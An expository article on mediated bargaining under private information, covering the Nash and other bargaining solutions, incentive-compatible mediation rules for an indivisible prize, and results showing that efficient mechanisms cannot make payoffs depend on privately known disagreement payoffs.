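# Third-party mediation between two privately informed bargainers with equal power: which bargaining solutions a mediator can implement

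## The bargaining problem and what the mediator does

Bargaining theory, a part of game theory, studies how parties divide the gains from an agreement that none of them can bring about alone. Mechanism design, a neighbouring field, studies rules for joint decisions among people who each hold some of the relevant information privately. Third-party mediation falls under both. Two parties, such as partners who each want to run the firm they own or states that claim the same island, have to settle something together. A neutral outsider hears each party in confidence, then picks an outcome by a rule that both knew in advance. Often the parties cannot simply buy each other out, and each often knows how well it would do if the talks failed, while the other can only guess.

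John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) gave the two-party problem its standard form and assumed that each side fully knows the other's preferences. Economists have since proposed several rival solutions, and Roger Myerson's *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (1984) extended Nash's solution to parties with private information. A mediator needs to know which of these solutions still work when the parties can misrepresent how they would fare without a deal.

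### Payoffs, lotteries and the disagreement point

Nash reduced a negotiation to a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs (x₁, x₂) that some agreement would give the two parties. The disagreement point (d₁, d₂) is the pair they get if they reach no agreement. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that an agreement needs the consent of both parties, while either one can bring about disagreement by refusing. The model leaves out everything else about the dispute, so two negotiations with the same feasible set and disagreement point get the same solution even if their subjects differ. Some critics of the theory object to this.

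The payoffs are utilities of the kind John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s, which are defined by choices between lotteries. If a party prefers A to B and B to C, we still do not know whether B is nearly as good as A or barely better than C. To find out, we can offer the party a choice between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, and vary p until the party is indifferent. If A has a payoff of 1 and C a payoff of 0, then B has a payoff of p. The payoff from any lottery is the average of its outcomes' payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. The zero and the unit are arbitrary for each party, so a payoff of 0.5 for each does not imply that they are equally happy.

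Lotteries also make more compromises possible. Two heirs who want the same house can toss a coin for it, which gives each an expected payoff halfway between the payoffs from getting the house and not getting it. Nash explicitly allowed that a fair bargain could let chance decide who gains.

Two parties bargain over one indivisible prize, worth 1 to whichever party gets it and 0 to the other. Each party is one of two types, "strong" or "weak", with equal probability and independently of the other, and knows only its own type. If they fail to agree, a strong party gets a payoff of 0.40 and a weak party gets 0.15. For a strong party, disagreement is therefore as good as a 40 per cent chance of the prize. If a lottery awards the prize, the parties' expected payoffs add up to 1, so the Pareto frontier, the set of payoff pairs at which neither party can gain without the other losing, is a straight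 line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Even two strong parties get only 0.80 in total from disagreement. A coin toss gives each party an expected payoff of 0.50, which is more than either type gets from disagreement, so both parties know in advance that both would prefer it to no deal.

Types of this sort can differ even when the players' circumstances are the same. In van Damme and Lang (2024), *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, two players must allocate a single dollar to one of them, and each gets 25 cents if they fail to agree. A player who dislikes risk attaches a higher payoff to a certain 25 cents than a player who does not, so when preferences are known, all the standard solutions give the more risk-averse player a better chance of the dollar. This reverses the familiar result, described in Kıbrıs's survey, that a party does better under Nash's solution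 when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. The results differ because agreement is a certain outcome in the survey, while in the dollar problem agreement is a gamble and disagreement is the safe option.

Neither the heirs nor the two parties in the prize problem have money to even out their payoffs. Utility is non-transferable in such a problem, meaning that no medium lets one party pass payoff to the other at a fixed rate. Nash's example of barter shows how this can reduce the total gain. Bill and Jack own nine small objects, each worth something different to each man. Under Nash's solution Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, which leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, but Bill gives it up because he can compensate Jack only with goods. If the same numbers were sums of money, Bill would keep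 the ball and pay cash, the total gain would be 18 instead of 17, and each man would gain 9. In the prize problem the parties can trade only probability of winning.

### The solutions when types are known

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one feasible payoff pair for every problem. Nash's solution picks the pair that maximises the product of the two gains over disagreement:

(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂), with x₁ ≥ d₁ and x₂ ≥ d₂.

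Nash derived the product from four conditions for a reasonable solution. The parties should leave no joint gain unused. A symmetric problem should have a symmetric solution. Changing the arbitrary units of either party's utility should not change the bargain. And if the parties would choose some agreement from a large set, they should still choose it when other agreements become unavailable. To prove that these conditions imply the product, we can put the disagreement point at zero and rescale the payoffs so that the pair with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible pair can then add up to more than 2, since mixing such a pair with (1, 1) would produce a larger product. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger symmetric set whose frontier is the line x₁ + x₂ = 2. Symmetry and efficiency select (1, 1) from the larger set, and by the last condition (1, 1) is also the solution in the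 original set.

That last condition drew the most criticism. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, arrived at a different unique solution from a different list of four axioms. In place of Nash's condition they put a monotonicity requirement: if the feasible set grows, and the best the other party could hope for stays the same, a party should not lose. Let a₁ be the most that party 1 could get from an agreement that leaves party 2 no worse off than disagreement, and define a₂ likewise. Their solution is the point on the frontier where

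(x₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂),

so that each party realises the same fraction of its greatest possible gain.

The egalitarian solution sets the two gains equal, x₁ − d₁ = x₂ − d₂, and takes the largest such pair. Its generalisation, the proportional solution, fixes the ratio of the gains at a constant that need not be 1. Both require the mediator to compare payoffs between people. Bossert (1994), in *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, defends such comparisons on the ground that impartial arbitrators routinely make them when they argue that one side's loss is less serious than the other's. The utilitarian solution maximises the sum x₁ + x₂. It also depends on comparing payoffs between people, but it ignores the disagreement point, so it can leave a party worse off than with no deal unless such outcomes are ruled out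 separately.

Kıbrıs's example of a country negotiating accession to the European Union shows how much the solutions can differ. The two sides bargain over the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the candidate may levy on imports from the Union. If they fail to agree, both get 0. In one version the Union's payoff is 1 − t and the candidate's is the square root of t, so the candidate is more risk-averse. The table compares the resulting tariffs with the results for the prize when a strong party 1 meets a weak party 2.

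| Solution | Tariff in the accession example | Chance that the strong party gets the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.33 | 0.625 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.38 | 0.625 |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 | 0.625 |
| Utilitarian | 0.25 | no unique answer |

The agreement in the last column comes from the straight frontier. Write t₁ and t₂ for the disagreement payoffs in the prize problem. Whatever the lottery, the two gains add up to 1 − t₁ − t₂, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. So Nash's solution coincides with the egalitarian one. The greatest gain open to either party is also 1 − t₁ − t₂, so equal fractions again mean equal gains. Party 1 gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus, which is to say the prize with probability

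(1 + t₁ − t₂)/2.

Two parties of the same type toss a coin for the prize. When a strong party faces a weak one, the strong party gets the prize with probability 0.625 and the weak party with probability 0.375, so each gets 0.225 more than its disagreement payoff. The utilitarian sum is 1 at every point on the frontier, so it cannot rank the lotteries. The midpoint of the whole frontier gives the strong party a probability of 0.5. The midpoint of the part that both parties prefer to disagreement, where the strong party's probability runs from 0.40 to 0.85, again gives it 0.625.

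### Equal power and a better fallback

Nash interpreted the symmetry condition as equality of bargaining skill. Equal power in mediation is a related idea. It means that neither party can dictate the rule and that a symmetric problem must receive a symmetric solution. A strong party and a weak party have equal power in this sense because they have equal say over the rule, even though their fallbacks differ.

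Bargaining power can vary while disagreement payoffs stay fixed. The weighted version of Nash's solution raises the parties' gains to the exponents p₁ and p₂, which add up to 1. In the prize problem, party 1 then gets t₁ + p₁(1 − t₁ − t₂). A strong party facing a weak one gets 0.40 if it has no power, 0.625 if power is equal, and 0.85 if it has all the power, so that the weak party gets only its disagreement payoff. A coin toss to decide who dictates also gives the strong party 0.625 on average. This kind of random dictatorship underlies one of the three axioms in Myerson's solution for parties with private information.

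In Pęski (2024), *Bargaining with Mechanisms*, two players with private values for a single good bargain in rounds, with money available. In each round, a random draw selects one player to propose any procedure for settling the matter, and a player's bargaining power is the probability of being selected. The proposal may reveal the proposer's type, which may change whether the other player accepts. Economists call this the informed-principal problem. A mediator who knows neither player's type avoids it, because announcing a rule reveals nothing about either type.

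Disagreement payoffs still affect the bargain. A solution satisfies disagreement-point monotonicity if raising one party's disagreement payoff, with everything else fixed, never gives that party a worse deal. William Thomson proved in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987) that the best-known solutions, including the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions, have this property. In the prize problem, each 0.01 increase in party 1's disagreement payoff raises its chance of getting the prize by 0.005.

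Negotiation handbooks give the same idea as practical advice. Roger Fisher and William Ury coined the term BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", in their 1981 book *Getting to Yes*. The conflict-resolution site CRInfo (2003) defines it as the best you can do without the other side. Fisher and Ury advise negotiators to improve it, because "The better your BATNA, the greater your power". By "power" they mean the quality of the fallback, not a say over the rule. *Best Alternative to a Negotiated Agreement*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, adds that a negotiator can also weaken the other side's fallback. It gives the example of Amazon warehouse workers near Minneapolis who won some concessions by organising, since the company would have struggled to replace them all. In the formula, a fall in t₂ helps party 1 exactly as much as an equal rise in t₁, so either tactic can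 help.

The advice has a limit even when both parties have complete information. Van Damme and Lang mention the outside option principle of Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky, by which a threat to leave counts only if it is credible. If the parties would otherwise split the prize evenly, a party that could get 0.40 by leaving has no reason to leave, so this option should not change the bargain. The standard solutions instead treat 0.40 as the point from which both sides measure their gains.

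### The mediator's procedure

Because types are private, nobody can simply plug t₁ and t₂ into the formula. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, describes a trustworthy central mediator with whom each individual communicates separately and confidentially. For the prize, the mediator first announces a mechanism, a rule that lists for every pair of reports the probabilities that party 1 gets the prize, that party 2 gets it, and that the talks end in disagreement. Each party, already knowing its own type, decides whether to take part. Those that take part privately tell the mediator whether they are strong or weak. The mediator then runs the lottery listed for that pair of reports.

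Confidentiality keeps either side from adjusting its report to the other's. Diplomats have long used confidential mediation. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, trace the popularity of "shuttle diplomacy", in which the mediator meets each disputant separately, to Henry Kissinger's missions in the Middle East in the early 1970s. According to a count they cite, mediators took part in 30 per cent of international crises between 1918 and 2001.

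The mediator must also be able to commit to the rule. A mechanism may prescribe disagreement for some reports, and the mediator must then end the talks even if there is an agreement both parties would prefer. Hörner and colleagues argue that mediation may work no better than direct talks when mediators cannot make this commitment.

Their paper distinguishes an arbitrator, who collects the reports and makes a binding decision, from a mediator in the strict sense, who only recommends an outcome that takes effect if both parties accept it. Courts can enforce an arbitrator's award between companies, but sovereign states recognise no one who could enforce an award between them. The theory of efficient agreements, of the generalised Nash solution and of Myerson's neutral solution assumes that the mediator has an arbitrator's authority, so the outcome binds both parties once they have chosen to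 take part. The section "When the mediator can only recommend" drops that assumption.

With enforcement in hand, an obvious rule to announce is the complete-information answer itself, applied to whatever the parties report. These are party 1's chances of the prize:

| | Party 2 reports strong | Party 2 reports weak |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 reports strong | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| Party 1 reports weak | 0.375 | 0.500 |

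The rule never ends in disagreement and treats the parties alike. However, the mediator cannot check the parties' reports, and reporting "strong" instead of "weak" raises a party's chance of getting the prize by 0.125, whatever the other party reports.

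## Why parties misreport, and the constraints on the mediator

Suppose the mediator applies this rule and both parties tell the truth. Half the time a weak party faces a strong opponent and gets the prize with probability 0.375. The other half of the time it faces another weak party and gets the prize with probability 0.5, so its overall chance is 0.4375. If it claims to be strong, those probabilities rise to 0.5 and 0.625, and its overall chance rises to 0.5625, the same as an honest strong party's. The claim helps whichever type the opponent reports, so a weak party gains by lying whether or not its opponent is honest. Everyone therefore claims to be strong, and the mediator tosses a coin every time. A strong party that meets a weak one gets the prize with probability 0.5 instead of the 0.625 that Nash's solution would give it.

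Lying about one's tastes can have a similar effect. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studies two parties dividing several goods, who can report any utility functions they like to a bargaining formula. For a class of formulas that includes Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, an equilibrium can give the parties whatever they would buy at market prices if they had equal incomes. In the prize problem the parties misreport their fallbacks rather than their tastes, but the coin toss fits the same pattern, since equal incomes would buy equal chances of the prize.

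The risk of losing the deal sometimes limits exaggeration. In an example from Myerson's 2007 lecture, an object is worth $0 or $80 to its seller and $20 or $100 to a buyer, all with equal odds. The mediator proposes the price halfway between the reported values whenever trade would benefit both. The weak types are the seller with the value of $0 and the buyer with the value of $100. If the buyer is honest, a weak seller expects a profit of $30 from honesty and $45 from claiming a value of $80. But if both parties claim to be strong, they don't trade. If the seller always claims to be strong, a weak buyer does best to admit its weakness and buy at $90. In another equilibrium, each weak party claims to be strong 60 per cent of the time. The Nash rule for the prize doesn't limit exaggeration this way because it never ends in disagreement.

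### Why direct reports are enough

The mediator could use countless other procedures, such as carrying offers back and forth or setting a deadline, but the revelation principle makes it unnecessary to check each one. A mediator can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any procedure by asking each party for its type and applying a rule under which each party does best by reporting honestly if the other does.

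*Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, traces the revelation principle to Allan Gibbard's 1973 work. Several economists, including Myerson, then independently extended it to parties who are uncertain about one another's types. Myerson's *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem* (1977) connected it with bargaining.

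To prove this, suppose that in some procedure a weak party does best to open with a high demand and give way on the third day, while a strong party does best to hold out to the end. The mediator can instead ask each party for its type and carry out the plan for that type on the party's behalf. If a weak party reports that it is strong, the mediator will hold out to the end for it. But the party could have held out in the original procedure and did at least as well by giving way, so it gains nothing from the false report.

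The same argument turns the failed Nash rule into a truthful one. Every type claims to be strong under that rule, so a mediator who makes that claim for everyone tosses a coin whatever the parties report. No party then has a reason to lie. A mediator cannot avoid the problem by expecting lies and correcting for them, because any correction that works in equilibrium is equivalent to some truthful rule.

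For the prize problem, the principle reduces the search to eight numbers, each party's chance of winning after each of the four possible pairs of reports. The conditions on these numbers are linear inequalities, so linear programming can solve such problems, though this one needs only a little algebra.

### The two constraints in symbols

Write π₁(r₁, r₂) and π₂(r₁, r₂) for the parties' chances of the prize when they report r₁ and r₂, and π₀(r₁, r₂) for the chance of breakdown. The three add up to 1. As before, t₁ is party 1's disagreement payoff, 0.40 or 0.15, which also identifies its type. Party 1 does not know party 2's type, so it averages over the two possibilities. Let W₁(r₁) be its average chance of the prize when it reports r₁ and party 2 is honest, and let B₁(r₁) be the average chance of breakdown. Its interim payoff, the payoff it expects when it knows only its own type, is

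U₁(r₁ | t₁) = W₁(r₁) + t₁ B₁(r₁).

The truthfulness constraint requires that no type gain from a false report:

U₁(t₁ | t₁) ≥ U₁(r₁ | t₁) for every type t₁ and every report r₁.

The participation constraint requires that each type expect at least what it would get without the mediator:

U₁(t₁ | t₁) ≥ t₁ for every type t₁.

Party 2 faces the same conditions. Van Damme and Lang write both constraints this way for any finite number of possible agreements. They argue that the participation constraint must hold for each type separately, because the parties know their types from the start and either can force disagreement. If the mediator could sign the parties up before they learned their types, a party would join whenever it expected at least 0.275, the average of the two fallbacks.

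Truthfulness in this sense requires only that honesty be a party's best policy on average against an honest opponent, not against every possible report. The Academy's paper also describes a stricter requirement, that honesty be best whatever the others do. In quite general settings without money, only dictatorship meets it. The weaker requirement gives the mediator more options but makes the mediator depend on keeping the reports confidential.

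### What counts as efficient

The two constraints do not guarantee a good rule. A rule that always ended in disagreement would satisfy both, since no report would matter and each type would get exactly its fallback. The mediator therefore also needs a test of efficiency, and with private information there are several. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares six of them, which differ in when the parties judge the rule and in whether the alternatives have to satisfy the truthfulness constraint.

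| When the parties judge the rule | Against all rules | Against truthful rules only |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone knows any type | Ex ante efficient | Ex ante incentive efficient |
| When each knows only its own type | Interim efficient | Interim incentive efficient |
| When everyone knows all types | Ex post efficient | Ex post incentive efficient |

A rule passes a test if no alternative is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. At the ex ante stage, "everyone" means the two parties. At the interim stage, it means every type of each party, so in the prize problem an alternative must be at least as good for the strong and weak types of both parties. At the ex post stage, the alternative must be at least as good for both parties at every pair of types.

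A change that helps at every pair of types also helps each type on average, and a change that helps every type also helps both parties before they learn their types. A rule that passes the ex ante test therefore passes the interim and ex post tests in the same column, but a rule can pass those two and fail the ex ante test. Suppose a good is worth 1 to each party in summer, but 2 to party 1 and 1 to party 2 in winter, and the two seasons are equally likely. Giving it to party 1 in summer and party 2 in winter is ex post efficient, because any change in either season would hurt someone. But the opposite assignment raises party 1's expected payoff from 0.5 to 1 and leaves party 2's at 0.5. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) explains the difference through weights on the parties' payoffs. Ex ante efficiency requires a single set of weights that justifies the outcome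 in every state, while ex post efficiency allows a different set for each state.

In the prize problem, the parties always get less in total from disagreement than from an award of the prize. With equal weights on the two parties, it is therefore optimal to award the prize at every pair of types, so any rule that never ends in disagreement is ex ante efficient.

The choice between the ex ante and interim tests matters when the constraints bind. In Myerson's trading example, the plan with the highest ex ante payoff gives each party $16.67 on average, with a weak type expecting $33.33 and a strong type nothing. Another truthful plan gives the weak type $25 and the strong type $5. Its ex ante average is $15, but a seller who already knows it is strong prefers it. Both plans are interim incentive efficient. Kim (2014), in *Endogenous Choice of a Mediator*, treats interim incentive efficiency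 as the minimum that informed parties should require, because if a rule failed this test, a third party could offer another that every type would prefer.

### The best truthful rules for the prize

If a symmetric mediator awards the prize when both parties are of the same type, it must give each an equal chance. When a strong party faces a weak one, let the strong party get the prize with probability q and the weak one with probability 1 − q. If both parties report that they are strong, the talks break down with probability a. After any other pair of reports, the mediator always awards the prize.

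A weak party that claims to be strong raises its chance against a weak opponent from 0.5 to q. Against a strong opponent, honesty would give it 1 − q. The false claim instead gives it a coin toss with probability 1 − a and its fallback of 0.15 with probability a, which comes to 0.5 − 0.35a. Since both kinds of opponent are equally likely, the claim does not pay as long as

(q − 0.5) + (0.5 − 0.35a) − (1 − q) ≤ 0, or q ≤ 0.5 + 0.175a.

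The mediator can set q at this limit, where a weak party does equally well by reporting honestly or by falsely claiming to be strong. A strong party then has an expected payoff of 0.5 + 0.0375a, and a weak party 0.5 − 0.0875a. Two strong parties meet a quarter of the time, so the overall probability of breakdown is a/4.

| a | Strong party's chance against a weak one | Strong type expects | Weak type expects | Overall breakdown |
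|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5875 | 0.51875 | 0.45625 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.5375 | 0.4125 | 0.25 |

The other constraints hold strictly. A strong party that claimed to be weak would never face a breakdown and would expect 0.5 − 0.0875a, the same as a weak party. Both types always expect more than their fallbacks.

A mediator can thus give a strong party Nash's share of 0.625 against a weak one only if a, the probability that two strong parties fail to agree, is at least 0.714. Nearly 18 per cent of all mediations would then end in disagreement.

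Breakdown after other pairs of reports would only make things worse. Let b be its probability after one strong and one weak report, and c its probability after two weak reports. The truthfulness constraint now limits q to 0.5 + 0.175(a − c) − b/2. With q at that limit, the payoffs are:

strong type: 0.5 + 0.0375a − 0.05b − 0.0875c

weak type: 0.5 − 0.0875a − 0.175b − 0.0875c.

Both types lose from any increase in b or c. Breakdown after two weak reports penalizes weak parties for reporting honestly, so the mediator has to cut the strong party's share to keep them from lying. Breakdown after mixed reports destroys 0.45 of joint payoff without deterring lies, because a weak party faces it equally often whether it lies or tells the truth.

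Every a from 0 to 1 is interim incentive efficient among symmetric rules. The proof uses a weighted sum of payoffs, 0.7 times the strong type's plus 0.3 times the weak type's. This sum is 0.5 for every member of the family, because the two effects of a cancel out. Raising b or c lowers it. Setting q below its limit also lowers it, because this takes as much from the strong type as it gives to the weak type, and the strong type's payoff has the larger weight. No truthful symmetric rule can therefore have a sum above 0.5. A rule that was at least as good for both types as some member of the family, and better for one, would have a sum above 0.5, so no truthful symmetric rule can do this.

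Asymmetric rules cannot do better either. The averaging argument that Hörner and colleagues use for their own model also applies here. If an asymmetric rule improved on a member of the family, so would the same rule with the parties' roles exchanged. The mediator could mix the two equally, and the mixture would still be truthful because the constraints are linear. But this mixture would be a symmetric improvement, which cannot exist.

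Before learning its type, each party expects 0.5 − 0.025a, so the plain coin toss (a = 0) is the only member of the family that passes the ex ante test. It is also the only one that is ex post efficient, because when a is positive, two strong parties sometimes get 0.40 each, while a coin toss would give them 0.50 each. The interim test doesn't determine a, because raising a always helps strong types and hurts weak ones. The bargaining solutions in later sections give different ways to choose it.

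These rules work only if the mediator keeps each report secret until it has received both. A weak party that doesn't know its opponent's report does best by reporting honestly, but one that knows it may do better by lying. With a = 1, a weak party that learned its opponent had reported weakness would claim strength and get 0.675 instead of 0.5. If it learned that its opponent had reported strength, it would report honestly and get 0.325 instead of 0.15.

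A truthful rule may also have dishonest equilibria, and the Academy's paper points out that the revelation principle leaves this problem open. With q exactly at its limit, a weak party 1 is indifferent between honesty and claiming strength, so it may always claim strength. Party 2, always facing a report of strength, then strictly prefers honesty, so this too is an equilibrium. It doubles the overall risk of breakdown from a/4 to a/2, and party 2 bears the loss. The mediator can remove this equilibrium by setting q just below 0.5 + 0.175a. A weak party then strictly prefers honesty however often its opponent lies, and a strong party still prefers to say that it is strong.

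### Breakdown as the price of a claim

The algebra follows from a simple fact about the two types. A strong party and a weak party value the prize equally, and they value losing it equally. They differ only in how much they mind disagreement. Combining the truthfulness constraints of the two types gives

0.15 × [B(strong) − B(weak)] ≤ W(weak) − W(strong) ≤ 0.40 × [B(strong) − B(weak)],

where W and B are again the average chances of the prize and of breakdown that follow each report. If both reports carry the same risk of breakdown, they must also carry the same chance of the prize, and the mediator cannot reward strength at all. To treat the types differently, it must attach a higher risk of breakdown to a report of strength. In the prize problem, then, no rule can reward a better fallback and also guarantee agreement. The next section explains how far this result extends.

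The inequality also implies that a party that reports strength must win the prize less often overall than one that reports weakness. With a = 1, an honest strong party gets the prize 33.75 per cent of the time and an honest weak party 41.25 per cent. The strong party is still better off, because half the time the talks break down and it gets 0.40. A weak party that claimed to be strong would get only 0.15 from each breakdown. Compared with a coin toss for the prize, a breakdown is worth 0.10 less to a strong party and 0.35 less to a weak one, and this difference lets the mediator test a claim of strength.

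Without money, a mediator can deter a weak party from claiming to be strong only by attaching a higher risk of breakdown to that claim. Payments would not help in this problem, because both types would value money equally, and a weak party would be as willing as a strong one to pay a fee for being treated as strong.

The mediator can always allocate the prize by coin toss, so she accepts breakdowns only to favour strong types. In other disputes some breakdown is unavoidable. In the model of Hörner and colleagues, two states contest a pie of size 1 that war would shrink. Suppose war leaves 0.8 of it, a strong state wins 80 per cent of what is left against a weak one, states of equal strength split it evenly, and each state is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong state then expects 0.52 from war and will not accept an equal split. To minimise war, the arbitrator has to promise a strong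 state about 0.6 of the pie against a weak opponent, and then has to deter weak states from claiming that share. Solving the model's constraints for these numbers shows that two strong states must go to war 57 per cent of the time, so about one dispute in seven ends in war. As in the prize problem, the weak type is just indifferent to lying, and only strong pairs fight. If strong states are rare enough, even war between every strong pair does not deter weak states from lying, and the arbitrator must also let some disputes between a strong and a weak state end in war.

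Where breakdown should occur also depends on what else the mediator can vary. Kim's model has only two outcomes, war and a fixed peaceful settlement, and a strong party prefers war when it faces a weak one. The mediator cannot offer the strong party a larger share, so it can favour that party only by letting it fight a weak one. Kim's efficient mediators therefore differ in the probability of war between a strong and a weak party. Raising that probability helps strong types and hurts weak ones, as raising a does in the prize problem.

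The mediator also has to be able to commit to the rule, because after a breakdown over the prize, two honest strong parties would each gain 0.10 by tossing a coin. But if weak parties expect the mediator to toss the coin after a breakdown, they lose nothing by claiming to be strong, and they will all do so.

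## Why efficient agreements ignore private disagreement payoffs

Van Damme and Lang (*Games and Economic Behavior*, 2025) prove that the conflict between rewarding a good fallback and guaranteeing agreement arises in a broad class of disputes that includes the prize problem. In their model, the parties choose from a finite list of agreements, and everyone knows what each agreement is worth to each party. Only the disagreement payoffs are private. Each party would rather have no deal than accept the other's favourite agreement, so they have to compromise. Everyone also knows that disagreement is wasteful, because for each possible pair of types, some lottery over agreements gives both parties more than disagreement does. In the prize problem, the only agreements are the two ways of awarding the prize.

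When types are known, the standard solutions never give a party a worse deal after its disagreement payoff improves. Type-dependence is a weaker requirement, met by any mechanism in which some party's interim payoff varies with its type, in either direction. Even this is incompatible with efficiency in most of the cases that van Damme and Lang consider.

### Independent types

Suppose that the two parties' types are independent. An efficient mechanism never ends in disagreement, so every report leads to some lottery over agreements. As in the prize problem, a party's types differ only in how much they mind disagreement, so they all rank these lotteries in the same way. They also have the same beliefs about what the other party will report. Each report therefore has the same expected payoff whichever type makes it. If one report had a higher expected payoff than another, every type would prefer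 it, so a truthful mechanism has to give all types of a party the same interim payoff.

This argument holds for any shape of the Pareto frontier, any number of parties, and a continuous range of types. Van Damme and Lang mention a similar result by Miralles (2012) about two people who must each receive an object and cannot pay each other. If their values are independent, no rule does better than random assignment, however strongly one of them cares.

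The outcome can still depend on the reports. Suppose the mediator awards the prize to party 1 if the two reports match and to party 2 if they differ. When both types are equally likely, each party has a 50 per cent chance of winning whichever type it reports, so neither has a reason to lie, and every type's expected share of the prize is 0.5.

### Correlated types

Bargainers' fallbacks are often related. If two firms want the same outside partner, the one with the partner's promise is strong and the other is weak, so their strengths are negatively correlated. When one firm claims to be strong, the other can tell from its own weakness that the claim is probably true. It seems that a mediator should be able to use this, and Van Damme and Lang write that they intuitively expected negative correlation to reconcile efficiency with type-dependence.

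Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that, when money is available, an auctioneer can use the correlation between bidders' types to implement any allocation rule and leave the bidders no profit from their private information. Because a bidder's type helps to predict the other bidders' reports, the auctioneer can attach to each report a bet on the others' reports that only an honest bidder would want to take.

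Suppose there is no money and the parties in the prize problem are of opposite types 90 per cent of the time. Party 1 is strong and party 2 weak with probability 0.45, the reverse has probability 0.45, and the two matching pairs have probability 0.05 each. The Nash rule still fails, because a weak party expects 0.3875 from honesty and 0.5125 from claiming to be strong. By van Damme and Lang's Theorem 1, if the frontier is linear and every pair of types has a positive probability, any efficient mechanism gives all types of a party the same interim payoff, however strongly the types are correlated.

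The proof treats the mediator's rule as a game in which party 1 picks a row r₁, party 2 picks a column r₂, and each party's payoff is its probability of getting the prize. An efficient rule always awards the prize, so if party 1 gets it with probability π₁(r₁, r₂), party 2 gets it with probability 1 − π₁(r₁, r₂). The payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum, and whatever one player gains, the other loses. On any other linear frontier, we can rescale the payoffs so that they also add up to 1.

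In Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, a referee draws a pair of moves from a distribution that both players know and privately tells each player its own move. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying while the other obeys. In the mediation, chance draws the two types and each party learns its own, which we can treat as a recommendation to report that type. Because the talks never break down, a party's fallback has no effect on its payoff from any report, and its type matters only as evidence about what the other party will report. The truthfulness constraints are therefore the same as the obedience conditions, so the mechanism is truthful if and only if the distribution of types is a correlated equilibrium of the game in which the parties choose their reports.

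By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, every such game has a value. Party 1 has a way of mixing its moves that guarantees it an average payoff of at least v₁ against anything party 2 does, and party 2 can guarantee itself v₂ = 1 − v₁. Any type of party 1 could ignore its recommendation and use this mix. Since the mechanism is truthful, honesty must pay at least as much:

U₁(t₁) ≥ v₁ for every type t₁, and U₂(t₂) ≥ v₂ for every type t₂.

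The two parties' payoffs, averaged over their types, add up to 1 because someone always gets the prize, and v₁ and v₂ also add up to 1. If any type of party 1 expected more than v₁, party 1's average would exceed v₁ and party 2's would fall below v₂, which is impossible. So every type of party 1 expects exactly v₁, and every type of party 2 exactly v₂.

*Correlated optimin* (2026) proves that every correlated equilibrium of a finite two-player zero-sum game pays the players its value. Theorem 1 needs slightly more, because each type has to get the value, not just the average across types. For this step van Damme and Lang credit a 1990 observation by Françoise Forges. Their proof covers finitely many types, and they conjecture that the theorem also holds when types form a continuous range.

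### Slight correlation rules out almost everything else

In *Mechanisms without transfers for fully biased agents*, Kattwinkel, Niemeyer and colleagues (2023) found the same link to zero-sum games in a different setting. A principal must choose between two options. One agent always wants the first and the other always wants the second, while the principal's preference depends on what the agents know. For example, a manager may have to divide a fixed budget between two departments whose heads both want more money. Kattwinkel and colleagues prove that a rule is truthful only if every type is indifferent among all the reports it could make.

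To see why, suppose that a strong party 1 expected v₁ from honesty but less from claiming to be weak. Party 2 could ignore its own type and draw its report at random, using the probabilities that the strong party 1 assigns to each report. Party 1 would then get at most v₁ on average, and less when it reported weakness, so party 2 would average more than v₂. But party 2 gets exactly v₂ from honesty, so the mechanism would not be truthful.

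Once types are correlated, this indifference leaves the mediator with very few options. Let p be the probability that a strong party 1 attaches to facing a strong opponent, and let p′ be the probability that a weak party 1 attaches to it. For each report r, both types must expect v₁:

p π₁(r, strong) + (1 − p) π₁(r, weak) = v₁

p′ π₁(r, strong) + (1 − p′) π₁(r, weak) = v₁.

Subtracting one line from the other gives

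(p − p′) × [π₁(r, strong) − π₁(r, weak)] = 0.

If p and p′ differ at all, party 1's chance of the prize must equal v₁ for every pair of reports. So with two types on each side, even the slightest correlation leaves only lotteries that ignore both reports.

Van Damme and Lang's Proposition 3 extends this to more types. It requires that no type's belief about the other party be a weighted combination of the beliefs of the same party's other types, a full-rank condition that Crémer and McLean also used. Under this condition, even the payoffs after all types are known must be constant. Kattwinkel and colleagues reach the same conclusion but note that the condition can fail in ordinary cases. Suppose each party has five possible fallbacks, and the two parties' fallbacks are related only because both depend on whether the economy is growing or shrinking. Every type's belief is then a combination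 of the same two basic beliefs, so the condition fails. Parties then report truthfully even under some rules that respond to their reports, but every type still expects the same payoff.

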